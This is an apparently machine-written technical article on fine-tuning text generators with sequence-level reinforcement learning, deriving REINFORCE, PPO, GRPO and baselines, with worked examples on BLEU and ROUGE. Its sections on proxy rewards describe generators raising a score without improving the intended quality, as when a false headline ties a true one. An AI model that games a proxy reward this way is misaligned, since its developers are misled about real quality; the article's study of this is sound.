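# Fine-tuning text generators by reinforcement learning on sequence-level rewards, and the unintended effects of the reward

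## Generating text as a series of decisions, and scoring the whole

Reinforcement learning on sequence-level rewards fine-tunes a text generator, such as a translation system, a summariser or a chat assistant. The generator writes a complete output, a program or a person gives that output a single score, and the training algorithm changes the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Researchers brought the method to neural text generators in the mid-2010s, using automatic scores for translations, headlines and image captions. Companies now use it to train large language models. The score nearly always stands in for a quality that is harder to measure, such as whether a summary is accurate and readable, and a generator can raise its score without improving that quality.

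### One token at a time

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To write, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For tasks such as translation and summarisation, where the model writes an output $y$ in response to an input $x$, Gârbacea and Mei (2020), in *Neural Language Generation*, give the factorisation in essentially this form:

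$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $T$ is the length of the text. Suppose a headline-writing model gives "union" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "sues" 0.5 after "union", and "airline" 0.3 after "union sues". The three words together then have probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03.

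Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same input can yield many different outputs. Reinforcement learning depends on sampling because it compares outputs that the model might have written.

Maximum-likelihood training is the standard way to set the parameters. It needs reference texts by human writers, and it minimises the negative log-probability of each reference token $y^*_t$ given the reference tokens before it:

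$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Each update makes the human writer's next token a little more probable. The model always predicts that token from the human writer's preceding text, even where it would have generated something different. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

### Two complaints about maximum-likelihood training

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook made an early case for reinforcement learning in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They first objected that the model trains on human-written prefixes but has to continue its own in use. A wrong word produces a context unlike any in training, which makes another wrong word more likely. They called this mismatch exposure bias.

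How much harm it does is still in dispute. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed a bound from imitation learning, the study of agents that copy an expert. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's average error per token when the preceding text comes from the expert. The total error $\mathcal{R}$ over a text of length $T$ that the model writes by itself then satisfies

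$$T\epsilon \le \mathcal{R} \le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower bound holds if a mistake has no effect on later tokens. In the worst case, the error at each step grows with the length of the text so far, and the total grows with the square of the length. Arora and colleagues measured this for a small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, which continued Wikipedia passages up to 512 tokens. A second copy of GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, served as the expert. Accumulated error grew almost quadratically. When they compared decoding methods, it exceeded the lower bound by 61% with greedy decoding and by 39% with plain sampling.

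He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They had a language model continue both real Wikipedia text and its own text, then divided the quality score of the first continuation by that of the second. If exposure bias were serious, this ratio should be well above 1 and rise as the prefix gets longer. The ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 for prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens when they used BLEU as the quality score. Even shuffling the words of a real prefix lowered the continuation's score by less than a tenth, so the model could recover from a badly damaged start.

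These results may be compatible. He and colleagues scored short continuations after fairly short prefixes, while Arora and colleagues added up errors over hundreds of tokens. Newer work also suggests that length and task matter. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the written-out reasoning of a larger one and compared its next-token probabilities on the larger model's text and on its own. The gap widened as the reasoning got longer. But *S$^2$LMR* (2026), a paper on a system that retrieves passages from long documents in several steps, found that teacher forcing did better. At the training length, the two methods came within 0.04 of each other on an exact-match score. On longer documents, the version trained on its own noisy predictions deteriorated faster.

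Exposure bias can also be addressed without a reward. One older method, scheduled sampling, replaces some of the human-written words in the prefix with the model's own words, but the training targets stay the same even when they no longer fit the prefix. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate this with the reference sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has so far written "I took a walk", the target for the next position is still "walk", so the model learns to repeat the word. On-policy distillation, a newer family of methods reviewed in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), avoids fixed targets by having a teacher model give guidance on text the student model has written. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) contrasts this with reward-only training, which lacks the teacher's feedback on each token.

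The other complaint, that maximum-likelihood training scores tokens one by one while readers care about the whole text, is harder to address without a reward. Dropping "not" from a summary changes one token and reverses the meaning. A good paraphrase of the reference gets no credit, because the loss only raises the probability of the reference wording. *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shi, Keneshloo and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mismatch in summarisation, where researchers trained models on likelihood but reported a different score. They could not use that score directly as the loss, because it counts matching words and so changes in jumps, while ordinary gradient training needs a smooth function of the parameters. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient estimator, needs only the value of the score for a sampled output.

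### Generation in the terms of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent makes a series of choices and receives rewards. Text generation fits this scheme closely, and Arora and colleagues spell out most of the correspondence. The state is the text so far, including the input, and the action is the next token. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model itself, which gives every possible action a probability in every state. Each action adds its token to the text, so if the state is "union sues" and the action is "airline", the next state is "union sues airline". This step involves no chance when a model writes a single text, whereas a robot or a game player has to deal with a world that responds unpredictably.

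The reward $R(x, y)$ comes at the end, once the text is complete. Training aims to maximise its expected value over the outputs that the policy would write:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations treat the entire output as one action rather than a series of actions, with the prompt as the only state. Both descriptions are valid, and under both it is difficult to tell which tokens earned the reward, because a text of perhaps thousands of tokens receives only one number.

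People use reinforcement learning mostly to fine-tune text generators, and rarely to train them from scratch, because there are so many possible outputs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are $10^{40}$ possible ten-word headlines, and almost all of them are gibberish with a reward near zero. Ranzato and colleagues could not get REINFORCE to converge from a random starting policy, so they began with maximum-likelihood training. A random model in effect chooses among all 10,000 or so words at each step, while one of their trained models chose among about 50. They then applied reinforcement learning to the last few words of each sentence and extended it toward the beginning a few words at a time.

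### BLEU and ROUGE

The first rewards were scores that researchers already used to evaluate their systems. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced one such score, *BLEU*, as a quick substitute for human evaluation of machine translation, which could take months. BLEU is based on precision, the share of a translation's n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that also occur in at least one human reference translation. With plain single-word precision, "the the the the the the the" scores 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", because "the" appears in the reference. BLEU therefore counts each word at most as often as it occurs in any single reference, which lowers the score to 2/7.

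The full score combines the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$, for runs of one to four words, in a geometric mean and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the length of the candidate text and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, the two-word translation "of the" could have perfect precision for single words and for pairs. The penalty reduces the score of a candidate half as long as its reference to $e^{-1}$, or about 37%, of what it would otherwise be.

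ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. In its basic form it measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the candidate. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The invented reference headline "union sues airline over unpaid overtime" has six words and five pairs. The candidate "union sues airline over pay" contains four of the words (union, sues, airline, over) and three of the pairs (union sues, sues airline, airline over), so its ROUGE-1 is 4/6 and its ROUGE-2 is 3/5. The table adds four other candidates for the same reference.

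| Candidate headline | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| union sues airline over pay | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| over sues pay airline union | 0.67 | 0 |
| airline sues union over pay | 0.67 | 0 |
| union sues airline over fraud | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| staff take carrier to court about wages | 0 | 0 |

The scrambled version keeps its full ROUGE-1 score because ROUGE-1 doesn't depend on word order. ROUGE-2 gives it zero, but also gives zero to a fluent headline that has the wrong party suing. The fourth candidate is false, yet it ties with the first on both scores. The last is a fair paraphrase but scores zero on both.

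The scores can still be useful for their original purpose. Papineni and colleagues found that BLEU ranked five sets of translations, two by humans and three by machines, in the same order as human judges did. But they warned that BLEU needs to agree with people only on average over a test corpus, and that its scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. A sequence-level reward applies the score to one output at a time, so training rewards the system for producing outputs that score higher than people would rate them.

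Ranzato and colleagues' results show an early sign of this. Their method raised the scores it trained on, from 13.01 under maximum likelihood to 16.22 for ROUGE-2 on news headlines, and from 17.74 to 20.73 for BLEU on German-English translation. But the headline model trained on ROUGE-2 scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the maximum-likelihood model, which had trained on neither score. Training on BLEU instead gave a BLEU score of 9.32. Both scores are supposed to measure closeness to the same human headlines, yet raising ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU, perhaps because ROUGE-2, as a recall score, does not penalize surplus words. Ranzato and colleagues took these numbers as a reason to train on whichever metric the test will use, but the numbers are at least as good a reason to ask what either metric was measuring.

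### Other rewards, and what they stand in for

Overlap scores need a human reference for every input, but other kinds of reward do not. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) made this the standard way to train assistants. A verifiable reward comes from a deterministic checker, such as a unit test, answer verifier or theorem prover (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026). Rubrics fall somewhere between the two. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each medical question comes with a list of weighted criteria, a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Rewards can also come from users, through ratings, thumbs-up clicks or signs that they want to keep talking.

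Each of these is a proxy reward, the quantity that training raises. The intended behaviour is what the designers hoped to get by raising it. The two can be very close, as when a proof checker scores a proof of a correctly stated theorem. They can also differ in ordinary use, because a unit test covers only the cases its author thought of and a click records only momentary approval. Even checking an answer against a known one can be imprecise. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the answer match in open-domain question answering as a noisy signal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. How quickly that happens depends on the proxy and on how strongly training optimises it.

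Text generators are now optimised for reward much more heavily than in 2015, though the mathematics has changed less than one might expect. Lambert names REINFORCE and two of its relatives, PPO and GRPO, as the central algorithms for training today's language models on rewards. *ReCo* (2026) describes the problem in terms that Ranzato and colleagues would have recognised: a policy writes a response token by token, and a verifier gives the completed response one reward. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power on balance than pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of web text. His example is Reflection AI's model Beam, which was pre-trained in under four weeks on 6,144 processors. Its reinforcement learning then took four weeks on about 10,500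 processors, with more than 100 million sampled attempts.

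## The REINFORCE gradient for a whole output

The objective $J(\theta)$ is the average reward over every output the model could write. There are too many possible outputs to list, so REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates the gradient of this average from a few sampled outputs and their rewards. Lambert expands the name as "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the output's log-probability.

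### Deriving the estimator

For a fixed input $x$, the expected reward is a sum over outputs:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)$$

Changing the parameters changes how probable each text is, but a given text keeps its score. The gradient therefore acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum directly, and sampling doesn't help yet, because the terms $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ are not probabilities. The log-derivative identity solves the problem. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

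$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a program can estimate it by sampling some outputs, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and taking the mean.

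The formula contains no derivative of $R$, so training uses only the reward's value. The reward can jump from 0 to 1 when a unit test passes, or come from a person clicking a button. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the gradient of the log-probability, as it does in supervised training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) states that the reward "weights a direction that makes the sampled response more likely". That paper trains models on random rewards with the same procedure, which works with any number as the reward.

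### The sampled word as a training target

At each position the network computes a raw score for every word in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum to get probabilities. Differentiating the log-probability of the sampled word $y_t$ with respect to the logit $z_{t,v}$ of word $v$ gives a simple expression, and one sampled output contributes

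$$R(x, y)\left(\mathbf{1}[v = y_t] - \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y_t]$ is 1 for the sampled word and 0 for all others. Ranzato and colleagues point out that maximum-likelihood training has almost the same gradient. There the human writer's word takes the place of $y_t$ and the reward factor is missing. In REINFORCE the sampled word acts as a "surrogate target", so the method amounts to supervised training on the model's own text, with each text weighted by its score.

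Suppose the model samples "airline", which had probability 0.3, and the finished headline scores 0.6. The gradient on the logit of "airline" is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.42. For another word with probability 0.1 at that step, the gradient is 0.6 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.06.

### A worked example

Any positive reward makes the sampled output more likely, even if the output is worse than what the model usually writes. For example, a model might have only three possible outputs, each with its own logit, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Its expected reward $J$ is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.48. The exact gradient of $J$ with respect to the logit of output $i$ is $p_i(R_i - J)$, the output's probability times the difference between its reward and $J$.

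| Output | Probability | Reward | Exact gradient | Estimate from sampling A | Estimate from sampling B | Estimate from sampling C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.036 | −0.06 | +0.42 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.104 | −0.04 | −0.12 | +0.80 |

A is the worst output, and the exact gradient lowers its logit. But the model draws A half the time, and when A is the only sample, the estimated gradient raises A's logit by 0.10 and lowers the other two. With a learning rate of 1, a step along the exact gradient raises the expected reward from 0.48 to about 0.51, while a step based on the single sample A lowers it to about 0.46.

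REINFORCE is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to the true gradient. For A's logit, the average is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × (−0.50) = −0.14. However, the estimate from a small batch can point far from the true direction. Subtracting a baseline such as the average reward reduces this variance, and here it also corrects the sign for A.

### One score for every token

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient for one sampled output is

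$$R(x, y)\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T), \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The same $R$ multiplies every term. In other applications of reinforcement learning, rewards arrive during the sequence of actions, and an action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it. A text generator receives its only reward after the last token, so every token gets credit for the whole reward.

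The invented headline "union sues airline over fraud" had a ROUGE-2 score of 0.60 against a reference about unpaid overtime. REINFORCE gives its false last word the same weight as the four good words before it. Only averaging over many samples can separate them. For any given prefix, the gradient of the next token's log-probability has mean zero:

$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

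If the choice of token doesn't affect the final score, the updates to that token's probability cancel out over many samples. The covariance between the token choice and the reward remains, and Lambert identifies this as the learning signal. But sampling cannot supply information that the reward lacks. "Union sues airline over pay" also scores 0.60 on ROUGE-2, so no amount of sampling would teach the model to prefer "pay" to "fraud".

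A reward that did check facts would score the two headlines differently, but the model might need many samples to identify the bad word. A critic, or value function, is a second network that can speed this up by predicting the final reward from an unfinished text. If its prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.1 when "fraud" appears, the training program can attribute the low reward to that word. The critic must learn to make these predictions during training, and when they are wrong, the program attributes the reward to the wrong words.

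Lambert notes that many implementations divide each output's sum by its length, a step that is not in the derivation. This also departs from equal credit, because each token carries a weight of 1/4 in a four-token output but 1/7 in a seven-token output. A long failed answer therefore gets a weaker push per token than a short failed one.

### MIXER: a supervised start, last words first

After REINFORCE failed from a random start, Ranzato and colleagues used a method they called MIXER, for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce (cross-entropy is another name for the maximum-likelihood loss). Adding REINFORCE to that loss was not enough, so they phased REINFORCE in gradually.

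For headlines, MIXER began with 20 passes over the data under maximum likelihood. In the next five passes, the model followed the human headline up to the last two words and sampled those two. REINFORCE trained the sampled words, and maximum likelihood continued to train the rest. Every five passes after that, the model sampled two more words, until it wrote the entire headline. For translation, MIXER began with 25 maximum-likelihood passes and added three sampled words at a time.

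Starting at the end makes the search much smaller, because with about 50 plausible words at each step, there are 2,500 two-word endings but about $10^{17}$ ten-word headlines. At first, the final score also depends on only two sampled choices, so it is easier to tell which choice helped.

The reward seems to account for MIXER's ROUGE-2 gain on headlines, from 13.01 to 16.22, because scheduled sampling, which uses no reward, scored only 12.18. The reward's effect on translation is less clear. Scheduled sampling alone reached a BLEU score of 20.12, about 0.6 below MIXER's, so most of MIXER's three-point gain did not need a reward. The networks were also very small by current standards, with 128 hidden units in the headline model.

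### When every output scores the same

The exact gradient $p_i(R_i - J)$ suggests why training fails from a random start. A random model writes gibberish, which all scores about the same, so $R_i - J$ is close to zero for every output the model is likely to write, and there is almost no gradient.

A pretrained model can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the three outputs have the same rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, but probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The expected reward is only 0.212, far below the maximum of 1.0, yet the gradient on the logit of the best output is 0.01 × (1.0 − 0.212), or about 0.008. Supervised training on that output would give its logit a gradient of 0.99, more than a hundred times as large.

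Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for rewards between −1 and 1. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the reward over the outputs that the model would write for an input $x$. Then

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert \le 6\, T\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

where $T$ is the output length and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a model that is uniformly bad learns as slowly as one that is uniformly good.

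To see how often this matters, they examined seven text-generation datasets with two small pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base. In three datasets, a considerable number of inputs had a low average reward with almost no spread. One of these datasets asks for one-sentence descriptions of tables, and the model often continued the input instead of doing the task, so all its attempts scored badly. Inputs with little spread also improved less. On the table dataset, the correlation between an input's initial spread and its later change in reward was 0.46 with reinforcement learning and 0.16 with supervised training.

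Failure to sample good outputs doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning stalls. Razin and colleagues tested this with classification tasks that had so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still stalled on inputs whose rewards varied little, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward. On the text datasets, higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and entropy regularisation didn't help, but a short supervised phase did. On a question-answering dataset, supervised training on 1% of the inputs for 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it got after the full supervised phase. These results suggest that MIXER's supervised start may be necessary, at least for models of this size.

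Later work finds the problem in much larger models too. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, so every advantage is zero when all the rewards are equal. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which covers training models with hundreds of billions of parameters, reports such groups early in training, when all the answers are poor, and late, when all are good. About 5% of groups still had identical rewards after several countermeasures.

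With a right-or-wrong reward, a group is wasted when its outputs are all right or all wrong. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ outputs and a success rate of $p$. With 16 outputs, a question that the model gets right 1% of the time produces a wasted group 85% of the time, while one it gets right 50% of the time almost never does. They trained a small network to predict which questions would give the most mixed results, and chose those for training. On a collection of over three million mathematics problems, five models reached plain GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps.

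*MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a REINFORCE step has a lower bound proportional to the variance of the reward. Prompts whose rewards don't vary may even do some harm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems on which a model's 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. Because these problems provided no reward signal, the updates were dominated by the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original version.

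### Reusing old samples

Writing the outputs is often the slowest part of training, so it is tempting to take several gradient steps on each batch. But the REINFORCE formula averages over outputs from the current model, and after one step the batch comes from a slightly older one. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

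In the three-output example, a full step along the exact gradient changes the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. A sample of A drawn before the step now has a weight of 0.90, and a sample of C has a weight of 1.15.

These ratios can become extreme for long texts because they multiply across tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become just 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole text is about 145. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, usually computes a separate ratio $\rho_t$ for each token and limits how far it can profitably move. For a token with advantage $A_t$, PPO maximises

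$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

where the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Suppose a good token had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it. PPO raises that probability as usual until it passes 0.12, and then the objective goes flat and the token stops contributing a gradient. For a bad token the same happens once its probability falls below 0.08. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, clipping does not apply, and the gradient can still pull it back.

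A limit on the ratio of new to old probability treats rare and common tokens differently. A token with probability 0.001 can gain only 0.0002 before clipping stops it, while one at 0.9 can rise to 1. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) uses a variant that limits the absolute change in probability instead. The choice of limit also affects how varied the model's outputs remain.

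PPO normally has a critic as well, so a training run may have to hold four networks in memory: the model, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the critic.

### The argument for going back to REINFORCE

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of PPO's machinery solves problems that don't arise with a pretrained language model. PPO came from settings such as games and robotics, where the policy starts out random and a large update can ruin it. A pretrained model already puts nearly all its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so they expected less noisy gradient estimates and less destructive updates.

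They tested this by varying and removing parts of PPO. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much it relies on its critic. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage is the actual final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. At lower values, the critic's predictions for later tokens increasingly replace the actual reward, which reduces variance but introduces the critic's errors. Of the four values they tried, $\lambda = 1$ gave the highest reward, and reward fell with each reduction. Clipping was active less than 5% of the time, and removing both the clipping and the ratios did not hurt performance.

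They also treated the whole output as a single action and dropped the critic. GPT-4 then compared the resulting models' outputs with the original ones in a dataset of summaries and a dataset of assistant dialogues. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) samples several outputs per prompt and uses the average reward of the other outputs as each output's baseline.

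| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four outputs per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE with a running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO without clipping or ratios, $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings, but the size of the gap may be misleading. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies averaging 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO. Such short replies suggest that this PPO run went wrong, and a better-tuned one might have come closer. RLOO's lead over REINFORCE comes partly from using several outputs per prompt. The stripped-down version of PPO still assigned credit token by token and came within three points of REINFORCE in every setting, so treating the output as one action made little difference to quality and mainly reduced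 the resources needed for training.

### What later practice kept

Since then, practitioners have followed Ahmadian and colleagues more in dropping the critic than in dropping clipping. *UNIPO* (2026), a tool for visualising these algorithms, describes GRPO as a dominant fine-tuning method. GRPO has no critic but keeps PPO's ratios and clipping. Lambert reports that one to four gradient steps per batch are common, but a system called DAPO takes 16, which makes outdated samples a bigger concern.

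Large training systems have another reason to keep ratios. They often generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Many systems therefore weight each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at, say, 2. The mismatch also means that the gradient of the next token's log-probability no longer averages to zero over the samples, so a nonzero average advantage pushes the model in a direction unrelated to which tokens earned the reward. A newer correction called score centering subtracts the gradient's average. According to Lambert, many leading labs quietly use it.

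Other methods change or replace clipping. GSPO computes one ratio per output, using the geometric mean over its tokens so that length doesn't inflate it. CISPO clips the weight but keeps a gradient for every token, because ordinary clipping can remove the gradient from rare words that matter, such as those in a key step of an argument. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty, citing instabilities that appeared as training was scaled up.

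Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the 2024 argument most directly, in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, taking two gradient steps per batch. GRPO trained almost as well when they removed only the ratio weighting, but became unstable when they removed only the clipping. So Ahmadian and colleagues seem to have been right that the correction for old samples is unnecessary with only a few steps per batch, but a limit on how far the model moves can still matter.

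Zhang and colleagues also found that GRPO with a single step per batch improved for a while and then collapsed, even though the samples always came from the current model, as the REINFORCE derivation assumes. The ratio is always 1 in this setting, so clipping has no effect. Adding a small KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. Yet Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 developers went from four updates per batch to one for their largest model to keep training stable. The size of each update may explain some of the difference. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges them when the rewards are close together. Dr. GRPO, a variant without this division, stayed stable without clipping throughout their 300-step run.

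Critics may also be coming back into use. Qi and colleagues found that standard PPO collapsed even in a small test on 1,460 mathematics problems that their model could already solve. Limiting the absolute change in probability fixed this at $\lambda = 1$, but training became unstable again at $\lambda = 0.99$, which is consistent with the 2024 finding about critics. They then restricted the critic's predictions to the possible range of the reward and trained the critic on actual final rewards. On larger sets of problems, the improved method used one output per prompt and matched or beat Dr. GRPO, which used 16. Answers in one of these experiments could run to 24,000 tokens, and credit for individual tokens is plausibly more useful there than in the 60-token replies of 2024.

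## Baselines that reduce the variance of the gradient

In the three-output example, sampling the worst output, A, made it more likely because its reward of 0.2 is positive. A baseline $b$ is a reference value that the training program subtracts from each reward. The difference, $R(x, y) - b$, is called the advantage. It is positive when the reward is above the baseline and negative when the reward is below it.

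### The expected gradient stays the same

Subtracting $b$ changes the expected gradient by the average of $b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. If $b$ is the same whichever output the model samples, it comes out of the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

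The probabilities of all outputs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the baseline's contributions cancel on average.

The proof holds if $b$ depends on anything fixed before the model samples, such as the prompt or the current parameters. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version for single tokens, in which the baseline for token $t$ may also depend on the tokens before it. But $b$ cannot depend on the sampled choice. If $b$ were the output's own reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing.

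The table shows the gradient estimate for A's logit in the three-output example, without a baseline and with the expected reward of 0.48 as the baseline.

| Sampled output | Probability | Estimate, no baseline | Estimate, $b = 0.48$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.26 |
| Average | | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Variance | | 0.0624 | 0.0048 |

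The average is the same, but the variance is 13 times smaller. Without the baseline, the program would need 13 times as many samples for an equally precise estimate. All three estimates now also have the correct sign.

### The best possible baseline

Write $s(y)$ for the gradient of an output's log-probability. The variance of the whole estimate, summed over all its components, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)^2\, \lVert s(y) \rVert^2\right] - \lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert^2$$

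Only the first term depends on $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the baseline with the lowest variance:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[R\, \lVert s(y) \rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert s(y) \rVert^2\right]}$$

The optimal baseline $b^*$ is an average reward that gives more weight to outputs with large gradients. In *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, Keane and Gao (2022) derive a more general form for a series of actions and prove that the expected reward is optimal when $\lVert s(y) \rVert^2$ is the same for every output $y$. This is true for A's logit alone, where the gradient is +0.5 if the model samples A and −0.5 if it doesn't, so no constant baseline can bring the variance below 0.0048. For all three logits together, $b^*$ is about 0.60. The total variance is 0.256 without a baseline, 0.040 with the expected reward and 0.030 with $b^*$.

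The expected reward thus achieves most of the possible reduction in variance and is much easier to estimate. Computing $b^*$ requires the squared length of a separate gradient for every sampled output, while ordinary training computes just one gradient for the whole batch. Keane and Gao show that the optimal baseline can be arbitrarily better in special cases, but found that the expected reward usually performed about as well. The exact expected reward for a real prompt is unknown, so most of the common baselines estimate it in different ways.

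### Running averages and learned predictions

The cheapest estimate is the average of all rewards so far. After $S$ training steps it is

$$b = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(x_s, y_s)$$

Ahmadian and colleagues used this running-average baseline in their plain version of REINFORCE. It takes almost no computation, but it is the same for every prompt. Suppose the running average is 0.5, and the model usually scores 0.9 on an easy prompt and 0.1 on a hard one. A worse-than-usual answer to the easy prompt, scoring 0.8, gets an advantage of +0.3, while a better-than-usual answer to the hard prompt, scoring 0.2, gets −0.3. The gradient estimate is still unbiased, but the differences between prompts add noise. An average over the entire run also lags behind the current rewards when the model is improving.

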